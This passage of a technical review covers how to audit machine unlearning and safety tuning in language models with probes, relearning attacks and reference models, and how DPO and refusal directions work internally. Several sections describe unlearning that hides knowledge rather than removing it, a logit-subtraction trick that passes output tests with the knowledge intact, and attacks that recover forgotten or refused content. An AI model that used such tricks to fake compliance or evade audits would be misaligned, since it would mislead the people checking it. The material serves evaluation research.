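Another option is to fit the probe without any forgotten material. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this for models trained on an artificial grammar, in which rules turn each symbol into a sequence of other symbols. The fine-tuning data keeps some of these rules and deletes the others. The paper fits a linear probe to identify symbols in sequences that use the kept rules, then tests it on sequences in which a deleted rule for the same symbol replaces a kept one. High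 accuracy can't come from the probe learning the deleted rules during fitting. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may still represent those rules, but differently from the kept ones. The equivalent for TOFU would be to fit a decoder on authors in the retain set and test it on those in the forget set.

### Training against the decoder

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), that trains the model to defeat such decoders. It minimises

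L_forget + αL_retain − (β/k)(L₁ + … + L_k),

where L_forget is the NPO loss, L_retain is the prediction loss on the retain set, and L₁ to L_k are the losses of decoders at k chosen layers. Each decoder is meant to be the best one for the current model. The minus sign rewards the model for making these decoders worse at predicting the forget set, while α and β set the weights of the terms. This is much like the adversarial removal of race and gender from tweets, with a decoder instead of a classifier. The team used four layers in each model, and training took about two hours longer than with NPO alone.

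The table gives results, in percent, for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU. The third column is the expected share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in 64 attempts. The fourth gives results after the team fine-tuned the model for 75 steps on part of the forget set.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct in 64 attempts | Correct after fine-tuning | Correct on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
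| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS had the lowest scores on the forget set before fine-tuning, but its advantage over NPO in 64 attempts was small, and after fine-tuning the two were level. PARS was more resistant on MUSE-News, where its match with the articles after fine-tuning was 26.8, against 41.3 for SAM, and its match with the answers was 45.3, against 50.1. These are reductions of 35% and 10%, although the paper's summary gives 61% and 19%. The summary also reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the scores in the table amount to 13.0% correct answers. It gives the reduction in correct answers over repeated attempts as 82.7%, but the table's scores amount to a reduction of 13%.

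*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) had run the same test on a never-taught version of the model, which provides a baseline for repeated attempts. The never-taught model gave at least one correct answer in 64 attempts to 56.5% of the questions, compared with 84.4% for the original model. PARS therefore closed a little over a third of the gap. A score can also be too low. In the 2025 study, a method called RULE, which repeatedly samples the model's answers and trains against the correct ones, reduced the figure to 2.9%. Such a model is much less likely to guess right than one that never learned the facts, so the two are easy to tell apart with this test.

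PARS has a similar problem on a test of whether text was in the training data. The test scores how probable each token is under the model, relative to the alternatives, and averages the lowest scores. On the forget set, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and the PARS model scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as an improvement because a high score suggests memorisation. But the MUSE benchmark counts an abnormally low score as a failure, called over-unlearning, because text that is far less probable under the model than unseen text also stands out.

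At layer 28, a decoder for the PARS model answered the stag party question with nonsense about Silicon Valley. This is only weak evidence that the information was removed, because layer 28 was one of the four layers that PARS had trained against.

### What the old and new models share

A decoder score for an unlearned model doesn't show how much of the original information the model lost. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tried to measure the lost and surviving information separately. They first trained linear probes at every layer to predict whether a prompt belongs to the forget set, rather than to predict a fact such as a birthplace. Forget-set membership remained decodable after all the unlearning methods they tested.

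They then applied partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources carry about a label:

I(Y; old) = lost + shared,

I(Y; new) = gained + shared,

I(Y; old and new) = lost + gained + shared + combined.

Here "old" and "new" are the hidden states of the original and unlearned models for the same prompt, and "combined" is information available only to someone who has both. Suppose half the prompts belong to the forget set and the old states show exactly which ones, so they carry 1 bit about membership. If the new states identify membership for half of all the prompts and reveal nothing about the rest, they carry 0.5 bits. The shared and lost parts are then 0.5 bits each, and both the combined part and the part found only in the new states are 0.

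There are three equations and four unknown parts, so the method needs a separate definition of one of them. Goel and colleagues define the shared part as what two probes can predict while agreeing with each other. They train one logistic probe on the old model's last-layer states and another on the new model's, and minimise

½(loss_old + loss_new) + β × (average difference between their predictions).

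With a large β, the two probes must give nearly the same probability for each prompt. The estimated shared information is the uncertainty about Y minus the probes' average loss. Each probe has its own weights, so rotating the new model's hidden states doesn't lower the estimate the way it would with a transferred probe. Goel and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound, because better probes might find more shared information. The bound is reliable only if the loss is measured on held-out prompts and the probes agree almost exactly.

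The table shows results on TOFU for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's outputs resemble those of a model that was never taught the material to be forgotten. Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain set. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Method | Forget quality | Lost (bits) | Shared (bits) | Lost + shared |
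|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Never-taught | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The never-taught model makes this audit more informative than the decoder study. Prompts contain authors' names, so a probe might learn which names belong to the forget set from any model's hidden states. If that explained the scores, the never-taught model should also have shared much information with the original, but it shared only 0.002 bits. The ranking of the five methods by shared information was the same for Gemma and Qwen models, where the never-taught models shared 0.003 and 0.002 bits. The ranking by forget quality was different in Gemma, where NPO scored 0.73 and RMU 0.56, although RMU had less shared information.

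The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact numbers. By the first equation, lost and shared information add up to the information about Y in the original model's hidden states. All five methods started from the same original model, so the sum should be the same in every row, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89. Some of the estimates must therefore be wrong, and an auditor shouldn't report that RMU removed exactly 0.81 bits.

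Goel and colleagues also tested whether shared information predicts how easily an attacker can recover forgotten material. One attack fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few harmless examples, and the other removed a direction associated with refusal from their hidden states. Across models and methods, the correlation between shared information and attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the refusal direction. For a standard test of training-data membership, the correlations were 0.24 to 0.51. Shared information thus accounts for 20% to 50% of the variation in attack success. This is enough to help decide which models to attack first, but not to replace the attacks. Some of the correlation may reflect general differences between unlearning methods, since the study included only five.

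The same two probes can flag individual prompts. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they give that a prompt belongs to the forget set, the risk score is

½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|).

A question about one TOFU author got 0.92 from the old model's probe and 0.85 from the new model's, for a score of 0.82. Another question got 0.95 and 0.17, for a score of 0.12. When the developer added a filter that made the RMU model decline to answer questions with high scores, forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.83. The filter changes only the output, so anyone with access to the weights could switch it off, and the hidden states would be unchanged.

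RMU has the least shared information in this study, but on WMDP, decoders recovered more from it than from any other method. The studies used different data and layers. Goel and colleagues' probes predict whether a prompt is from the forget set, while the decoders try to write the answer. The results would both be correct if RMU scrambled whatever marked a prompt as part of the forget set but left the facts in a form that a decoder could learn to extract.

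## Unlearning that passes the probe while the knowledge stays recoverable

An auditor who fits a probe to an unlearned model has to decide what score would count as removal. That score is often higher than chance, because a model that never saw the forgotten data may itself score far above chance. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that every claim of unlearning should name a reference model trained without the forget set. Unlearning shouldn't suppress an ability that the reference model has, but if only the unlearned model has the ability, the forget set still has some influence.

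### A network can recognise a class it never saw

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget one class of pictures at a time. They then froze each network and fitted a new linear layer to its last hidden states, using labelled pictures from every class, including the forgotten one. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports the same test on the same type of network, ResNet-18. Both studies also trained networks from scratch without the class. The CIFAR-10 dataset has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, so guessing gives 10% and 1%. The figures are the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent:

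| Network | CIFAR-10 (Gao and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 (Gao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (*Erased, but Not Gone*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 98.2 |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4 | 85.2 | 45.1 |
| Random labels for the forgotten class | 92.5 | 79.0 | – |
| Gradient difference | 67.1 | 67.2 | – |
| SCRUB (copies the original network except on the forgotten class) | 74.8 | 72.4 | 46.0 |
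| UNSIR (damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest) | 85.3 | 73.6 | 54.2 |
| POUR-P (projects the last hidden states) | – | – | 83.4 |

The unlearned networks themselves gave the right answer for the forgotten class at most 4% of the time, and the retrained networks never did.

The retrained networks score well above chance because features learned from other classes also describe the missing one. Suppose a network has learned to detect wings from pictures of birds and metal from pictures of cars, so birds have the hidden state (1, 0) and cars (0, 1). An aeroplane has both features, so its hidden state is (1, 1) even if the network has never seen one. A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −1.5 scores aeroplanes at 0.5 and birds and cars at −0.5, so it separates aeroplanes from the other two perfectly.

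Every unlearned network in the first column seems to have kept the class when compared with 10%, but only the random-label and UNSIR networks do when compared with 77.4%. On CIFAR-100, none of the methods scored above the retrained network, so the probe gives no evidence that anything survived. The evidence is much stronger when many classes are removed at once. After Gao and colleagues removed 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, the probe scored 30.4% on the retrained network and between 54.7% and 63.8% on the unlearned ones.

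On CIFAR-100, the retrained network did better than the original, possibly because the original had been trained on the same pictures used to fit the probe. The original's hidden states for those pictures may have been tidier than for new ones, which would make the probe work less well on new pictures. The retrained network had seen neither set.

The two scores for retrained models on CIFAR-10 also differ by 32 points. Gao and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for up to 300 passes through the data. *Erased, but Not Gone* started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, trained for 50 passes, and fitted its probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate. An auditor therefore has to fit the same probe to a reference model trained in the same way as the audited one, rather than use a baseline from another study.

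Gao and colleagues propose tying each class's output weights to the average hidden state of that class, so that a network can't forget by changing its output layer alone. With this change, UNSIR's probe score on CIFAR-10 fell to 31.2%, 46 points below the retrained network's. They count a score below the retrained network's as an advantage, which it is if the aim is to make a class hard to extract, but not if the network should behave as though it had never seen the class. The change also didn't work with random labels, where the probe still scored 85.7% and the network itself still recognised the forgotten class 80.7% of the time.

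### Similar probe scores but different recovery

*Erased, but Not Gone* also tests relearning by training each network on five pictures of the forgotten class until it recognises 90% of the test pictures from that class. The same test on ten retrained networks shows how fast a network learns the class with no prior knowledge of it.

| Network | Probe accuracy (%) | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point (%) |
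|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 45.1 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 70.2 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 70.2 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 46.0 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D had the same probe score, but POUR-D recovered about twice as fast. Amnesiac had the highest probe score of the four methods but did not recover within the limit. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to recovery, although the comparison is rough because each method had only three runs.

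SCRUB is the hardest case to interpret. Its probe score almost matched the retrained network's, and it recovered fastest. But by the time it recovered, it got every picture from the other classes wrong, as it would if it called everything an aeroplane, so its quick recovery is weak evidence of stored knowledge. Its hidden states did differ from those of retrained networks. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, an extra retrained network scored 0.80 against the ten references, the original network 0.58 and SCRUB 0.52. This gap could reflect damage to the network rather than retained knowledge.

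Relearning results can reverse between datasets. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with retrained ones after brief training on 20 forgotten examples. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity photographs. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Reference models with known contents

Before trusting a test of whether knowledge was removed, an auditor should check that it can distinguish a model that hides a fact from one that never learned it. This check requires models whose contents are known. Gao and colleagues made one simple kind by training only the output layer, which left the hidden states unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93%.

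Kaleem did this systematically for language models, using the 156 invented people and 12 birth cities. There were three kinds of reference:

- The taught model learned the cities of 108 people, including the 48 in the forget set.
- The never-taught model started from the same base model and trained for the same number of epochs, but without any text about the 48. Kaleem trained three copies with different random seeds, and they named the right city for 2 to 6% of the 48.
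- The frozen model is a taught model that Kaleem unlearned with NPO while holding its lower layers fixed. In one version of GPT-2 Small, only the last of the 12 layers could change. The hidden states below it are identical to the taught model's for every input, so any fact encoded there is still there.

Kaleem scored each of the 48 people in each model and calculated the AUROC between the two sets of scores. Based on answers to questions, the frozen models' AUROC against a never-taught model was 0.51 to 0.58, even with new phrasings, so they would all have passed an audit of behaviour. With linear probes, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.91, so the probes did detect the hidden facts. The other never-taught copies mostly stayed between 0.44 and 0.56, which shows how much difference the random seed could make.

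### Where the probe and relearning disagreed

Kaleem then applied the same tests to models unlearned with NPO and RMU, with no layers frozen:

| Test (AUROC against a never-taught model) | Frozen models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, best middle layer | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
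| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probe and relearning results disagree most clearly for RMU, where the probe score is near the never-taught level but relearning produces a large gain. The probe wasn't simply a bad test, because one had worked on the frozen models. It could detect facts left in untouched layers but still miss whatever made relearning fast.

The evidence for NPO is weaker than Kaleem's conclusion suggests. On Qwen3, its AUROC for relearning was about the same as its AUROC for the probe. With 48 people in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so 0.58 to 0.61 is less than two standard errors from no difference. Kaleem's case rests mainly on a second scale,

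position = (model's average − never-taught average) / (taught average − never-taught average),

where 0 matches the never-taught model and 1 the taught model. On this scale NPO scored 0.01 to 0.11 for a probe about three quarters of the way through Qwen3 and 0.70 to 0.84 for relearning. But the taught model already named every city correctly, so it had little room to gain, and a small denominator makes the position unstable. RMU's position for relearning was 3.2, which is hard to interpret as a share of anything. Kaleem acknowledges the instability and used only one never-taught copy for relearning, so nobody knows how much this result would vary between copies.

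The whole study has other limitations. The models have 124 million and 596 million parameters, and each fact is a single token, whereas real knowledge usually takes many tokens and is linked to other facts. Only two NPO runs on GPT-2 produced enough forgetting without too much general damage. After the first attempt on Qwen3, Kaleem had to relax the damage limit so that all three NPO runs could be included. The RMU result comes from one run that only just met the criteria for forgetting and damage, and gradient difference never met them on either model.

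Kaleem also found a bug that had invalidated an earlier version of the study. When prompts of different lengths ran in the same batch, GPT-2 processed the shorter ones at the wrong positions. The taught model then seemed to have learned only 38% of the 48 cities, although it had learned all of them. An auditor could easily mistake such an error for successful unlearning, so running the taught model through the whole procedure first is a useful check.

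### Answers that are too unlikely

Another of Kaleem's tests needs no hidden states. It compares the log-probability of the correct city with the value in a never-taught model. The averages for the never-taught models were −9.0 nats in GPT-2 and −11.4 in Qwen3. (Spreading the guesses evenly over 12 cities would give −2.5, so these models were often confident in a wrong city.) Every unlearned model made the correct city much less likely than that, with an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17. General damage explains part of the drop, which Kaleem measured on 48 people whom no model had learned about. The figures are in nats:

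| Model | Drop for people no model learned about | Further drop for forgotten people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, frozen | 10.0–14.1 | 8.6–22.7 |
| GPT-2, NPO | 15.9–16.8 | 7.8–9.7 |
| Qwen3, frozen | 13.4–21.4 | 38.8–44.3 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 10.0–14.6 | 13.2–31.5 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 |

The further drop was clearly above zero in every model, including those that passed the probe. It is good evidence that someone trained the model to forget these people, but weaker evidence that the model still has information about their cities. If only the correct city became less likely, the model must still distinguish it from the other 11, and an attacker could find it by choosing the least likely city. If all 12 fell equally, the drop doesn't show which is correct. Kaleem's figures compare people rather than cities, so they don't show which of these happened. An auditor could check by ranking the 12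 cities by probability for each person. The correct city would have an average rank of about 6.5 if the model had no information about it.

### How far hidden states moved

An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study used a rule based on activation drift, meaning how far training moves the hidden states. The rule called a change specific to the forget set if

average movement for forgotten people / average movement for control people ≥ 1.5.

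Kaleem tested the rule on cases with known answers. LEACE, which equalises class means, removed the linear information about cities from GPT-2, but its ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the rule rejected it. The rule also rejected the never-taught GPT-2 models, which had ratios of 1.02 to 1.26. On Qwen3, it accepted a frozen model with 27 of its 28 layers unchanged, because the ratio at the last layer was 1.60. It also accepted RMU, with ratios of 2.9 to 3.4, and rejected all the NPO runs.

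The rule fails because hidden states can move far without losing information, for example, when training adds the same vector to all of them. They can also lose a distinction by moving only a short distance to a common point.

Even the LEACE case needs care as a reference for removal, because the probe's accuracy after erasure was 0, below the 0.083 expected from guessing. This is probably an effect of equalising the averages over all 48 people and then leaving some out to test the probe. A similar effect may explain Rupa and Andy's scores below chance.

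### Retrained models differ from each other

A reference model that was never taught the facts to be forgotten varies from one training run to the next. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured this variation. They taught invented facts to nine language models from five families, with five random seeds each, and retrained a reference without the facts to be forgotten for each of the 45 cases. For one case per family, they then rebuilt the reference three times. The 90th percentile of the shift in loss on a single fact between rebuilds was 0.82 nats in the most stable family and 2.92 nats in the least stable. A smaller difference between an unlearned model and one reference could be retraining noise. These thresholds are uncertain because they are based on only three rebuilds per family.

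Their main criticism concerns "trained probes", their term for prompts (not classifiers) that phrase a fact in ways the models had already seen in training or unlearning. Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on these phrasings. On new phrasings, however, their loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than it would be for facts they had never learned, which makes the answer about 17 times more likely. These models had stopped giving the answer to familiar wordings but still had much of the knowledge when the wording changed.

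Kaleem cites this figure as the same effect as the unlikely answers above, but it shows the opposite. Yang and Yeung also find that gradient ascent and NPO can push the loss far above the reference, which does agree with Kaleem's finding. A method may make an answer too unlikely in the phrasings it trained on and leave it too likely in others. An auditor therefore needs new phrasings for both the behavioural test and the probe.

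They also ran the retrained references through their own criteria. Only 1 of the 45 references met one set of fixed thresholds, which required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on retained facts. Even among the 45 taught models, only 4 met that requirement. A better test compared how the loss had changed on forgotten facts and on facts the model had never learned. It rejected all 45 taught models and accepted 44 of the references. But passing is still weak evidence, because only 28% of the 322 unlearned models that passed were within retraining noise of the level for facts the model had never learned.

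Tests of outputs alone are also easy to defeat. Yang and Yeung took the taught models and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers to be forgotten, which leaves all the knowledge in place. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed all of their output tests. A developer who knew about Kaleem's log-probability test could choose the amount to subtract so that the answer is about as likely as in a never-taught model.

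For some facts, the only adequate baseline is a model retrained without them. On TOFU's invented authors, a model that never saw the forgotten authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, compared with about 8 on completely new questions. It could evidently infer a lot from the style of the answers about the other authors. Every unlearned model therefore seemed to have kept the knowledge when the new questions were used as the baseline.

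Retraining a large model for each audit would be very expensive. The 6.9-billion-parameter models released with *Deep Ignorance* (2025) are a partial substitute at a larger scale. One was trained on 550 billion tokens without content filtering, and others were trained on filtered data. An auditor could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one, although a filter may miss some of the target material or remove other useful text.

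### Fine-tuning on other facts

Kaleem's relearning test follows a design by Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly to Llama 3 8B. The four datasets covered dates of historical events, general exam questions, hazardous knowledge and random birthdays. Each attack fine-tuned the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. Their measure was

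recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores leaves 36.6 of the original's 45 points, or 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

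Two checks make the result more convincing. A model that had never learned the random birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the test questions after the same fine-tuning, so that training itself taught it very little. Two years before Kaleem, Deeb and Roger also built a model with knowledge hidden in a known place. They taught it the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the upper half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 32%, but fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 92%.

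Deeb and Roger had already warned that probes read hidden states and can miss information in the weights. They gave the example of RMU, where jailbreak prompts could still extract answers that probes didn't find. Their own test can also miss information, because recovering some facts might not help recover the rest if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The attack raised accuracy on hazardous questions by 27 points in the version unlearned with RMU and by 30 points in one unlearned with a variant of RMU. Some other versions regained little, but this is not evidence that the knowledge was removed, because they had changed so much on ordinary text that their general abilities had collapsed.

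The gain from relearning also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, because a model that forgot less has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for this by running Deeb and Roger's attack on every saved checkpoint and comparing those with nearly equal starting accuracy. Among these checkpoints, its method still allowed less recovery than the baseline on both datasets.

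Attackers may be able to recover forgotten knowledge without having any of the forgotten data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training pictures, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten pictures, brought accuracy on them back to nearly 100%, while a network retrained without those pictures stayed at 50%. This is unusually clean evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the retrained network shows that the fine-tuning couldn't have taught it.

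The high recovery rates from 2024 don't apply to every unlearning method. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a language model that unlearned facts on five topics. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on two of them, it answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. Within one topic, fine-tuning on ten questions recovered one of the other ten. These samples are small, and recovering facts on a different topic is harder than recovering other facts of the same kind.

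### Why a model might relearn what a probe can't find

The explanations proposed so far are hypotheses. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to those of the taught model even when the hidden states no longer carry a linear signal. Suppose each person's city is stored as a vector, which the model adds to the hidden state with strength

m = max(0, s − t).

Here s is 1 when the prompt names that person and 0 otherwise, and t is a threshold that all the people share. In the taught model t = 0, so the right city is added at full strength. If unlearning raises t to 1, then m is 0 for everyone and no hidden state contains a city, so every probe fails. But the stored vectors haven't changed. Fine-tuning on half the people can bring t back to 0, which also restores the cities of the other half. If each person had a separate threshold, the same fine-tuning wouldn't restore the other half's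 cities, which is the case Deeb and Roger warned about.

The image experiments in *From Dormant to Deleted* fit this idea. Networks resisted relearning better when their weights were further from the original network's, and when networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights performed badly. Weight distance may only be correlated with the real cause, though, and Kaleem didn't test it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes a related mechanism, in which unlearning creates neurons that suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it. Fine-tuning would then only have to switch those neurons off to recover the knowledge.

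The hidden states may also still contain the fact, and the probe missed it. In Kaleem's RMU model, the logit lens had an AUROC of 0.76 when the linear probe was near 0.5. Unlike the lens, a probe has to learn a direction for each city from few people and may miss a weak trace. The trained decoders that recovered answers from RMU models also suggest that the fact can remain in the hidden states. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* suggests that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components of the hidden states and leaves the minor ones. A probe with a penalty on its weights could easily miss the minor components, just as it can miss information when training shrinks the hidden states.

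Part of the recovery may have little to do with particular facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the return of forgotten content after harmless fine-tuning to shared syntax. If unlearning taught a model to fail on sentences of a certain form, new examples of that form could undo the failure for every fact at once. Kaleem's prompts all used the same few templates, so the study can't distinguish this explanation from the others.

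An auditor could distinguish some of these accounts by saving checkpoints during relearning and probing each one on the people left out of the relearning data. If the cities are only in the weights, even a strong probe should fail at the start of relearning and improve as the answers return. If the cities were already in the hidden states, a nonlinear probe, or one fitted at more layers and token positions, should find them before relearning begins. The auditor would also need to run the same probes on the never-taught model, since a stronger probe may raise its score too.

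## Safety tuning: what changed inside and what changed in the answer

Unlike unlearning, safety tuning often shouldn't remove information from a model. To refuse a request for help building a bomb, a model has to distinguish it from harmless requests, so a probe that still detects harmful requests after tuning is not evidence that the tuning failed. The auditor wants to know whether the model lost a tendency to produce harmful text or learned a different response to the same hidden states. If it learned a different response, that response may not carry over to prompts unlike those used in training.

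### Toxic vectors that stayed in the weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this question in GPT-2 Medium, with toxic language as the harmful behaviour. They fitted a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless online comments, using the last layer's hidden states averaged over each comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, but they mainly used it to search the model's weights. Each layer of GPT-2 adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the hidden state, as in the work on concept vectors, and the model has 98,304 of these vectors. They selected the 128 closest to the probe's direction. The closest ones promoted swear words and insults.

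Subtracting the probe's direction from the last hidden states lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The team then used the same probe to generate toxic continuations, paired them with harmless ones, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. This lowered the score to 0.208. Yet the toxic vectors hardly changed, and all the model's weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before training.

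The vectors' coefficients fell. Each coefficient is GELU(h·k), where h is the hidden state and k is a second stored vector that acts as a detector. GELU returns roughly h·k when h·k is well above zero and a small negative number when it is somewhat below. Suppose k has length 1 and h·k = 2, so the toxic vector has a coefficient of about 1.95, and 2,000 vectors in earlier layers are inactive, with coefficients of −0.1. If DPO moves each of those 2,000 vectors by 0.01 along k, each move changes h·k by −0.001, for a total of −2. The toxic vector's coefficient falls to zero, although no stored vector has moved far. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the hidden state had shifted in one direction and many earlier vectors had shifted in the opposite direction.

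The high cosines are weak evidence by themselves, because light fine-tuning for almost any purpose would leave the weights nearly unchanged. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) also revised the explanation. It describes a test in which the original model used the post-DPO coefficients only for the vectors closest to a toxicity probe. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The toxic vectors had survived, as Lee and colleagues reported, but most of DPO's effect didn't come from switching them off.

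### Recognising harm and refusing

Safety tuning also changes how a model responds to harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states in instruction-tuned models at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At each position, they located the clusters formed by harmful instructions the model refused and harmless ones it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, the harmful instructions it accepted and the harmless ones it refused.

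Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted cluster at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. An auditor who probed only the end of the prompt could therefore conclude that the model hadn't recognised a harmful request, when a probe a few tokens earlier would have shown that it had.

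The difference between the cluster averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between them. Adding either direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two by counting refusals. They instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

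The second half of that result is ambiguous, because the refusal direction promotes words like "No" anyway. A request about making a bomb gives a clearer test. The model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more harmful, the model should still have answered "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The signal for harmfulness was largely unchanged, so a model can stop refusing without losing its ability to recognise harm. They didn't study base models, so their results don't show what safety tuning had added. But Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests transferred from base to tuned models, while Du and colleagues' refusal directions mostly didn't. This suggests that tuning adds a new response to a distinction the base model already represents.

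*HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable. It reports that jailbreak prompts suppress both, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed high for some jailbreaks. The paper proposes fine-tuning that ties the directions together, which would make a probe along either one weaker evidence, as with RMU.

Probes for harmfulness can also succeed by recognising words. In an exploratory report on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary lowered the AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8. On the rewritten prompts, it rose during training and was high in the post-trained versions.

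### Measuring probes and answers on one scale

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text, and whether a statement was true. Neither task involved refusal. Both have known answers, so Laubrock could score the probe and the model against the same labels.

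For authorship, the model's score for each text was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the options. Laubrock calculated the AUROC of these scores and converted it to a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z gives the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the curve lies. A d′ of 0 means no separation, and 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A negative value means that the model gave human texts higher scores for "AI" than it gave AI texts. Like the AUROC, d′ doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a general preference for answering "human" can't make it negative.

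The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock kept texts that shared a human original in the same split. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers often had a d′ near or below zero, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Starting from chance, a drop of that size would take the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.41. Some drops were larger. For example, the d′ of Gemma 3 12B's answers on the textbook summaries fell from 1.64 to 0.68.

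The decline is an average and did not occur in every combination of model and corpus. It occurred in 14 of 18 with the main prompt, but in only 8 with every one of the three prompts Laubrock tried. Giving the models 16 labelled examples usually improved their answers, but the post-trained model was still worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

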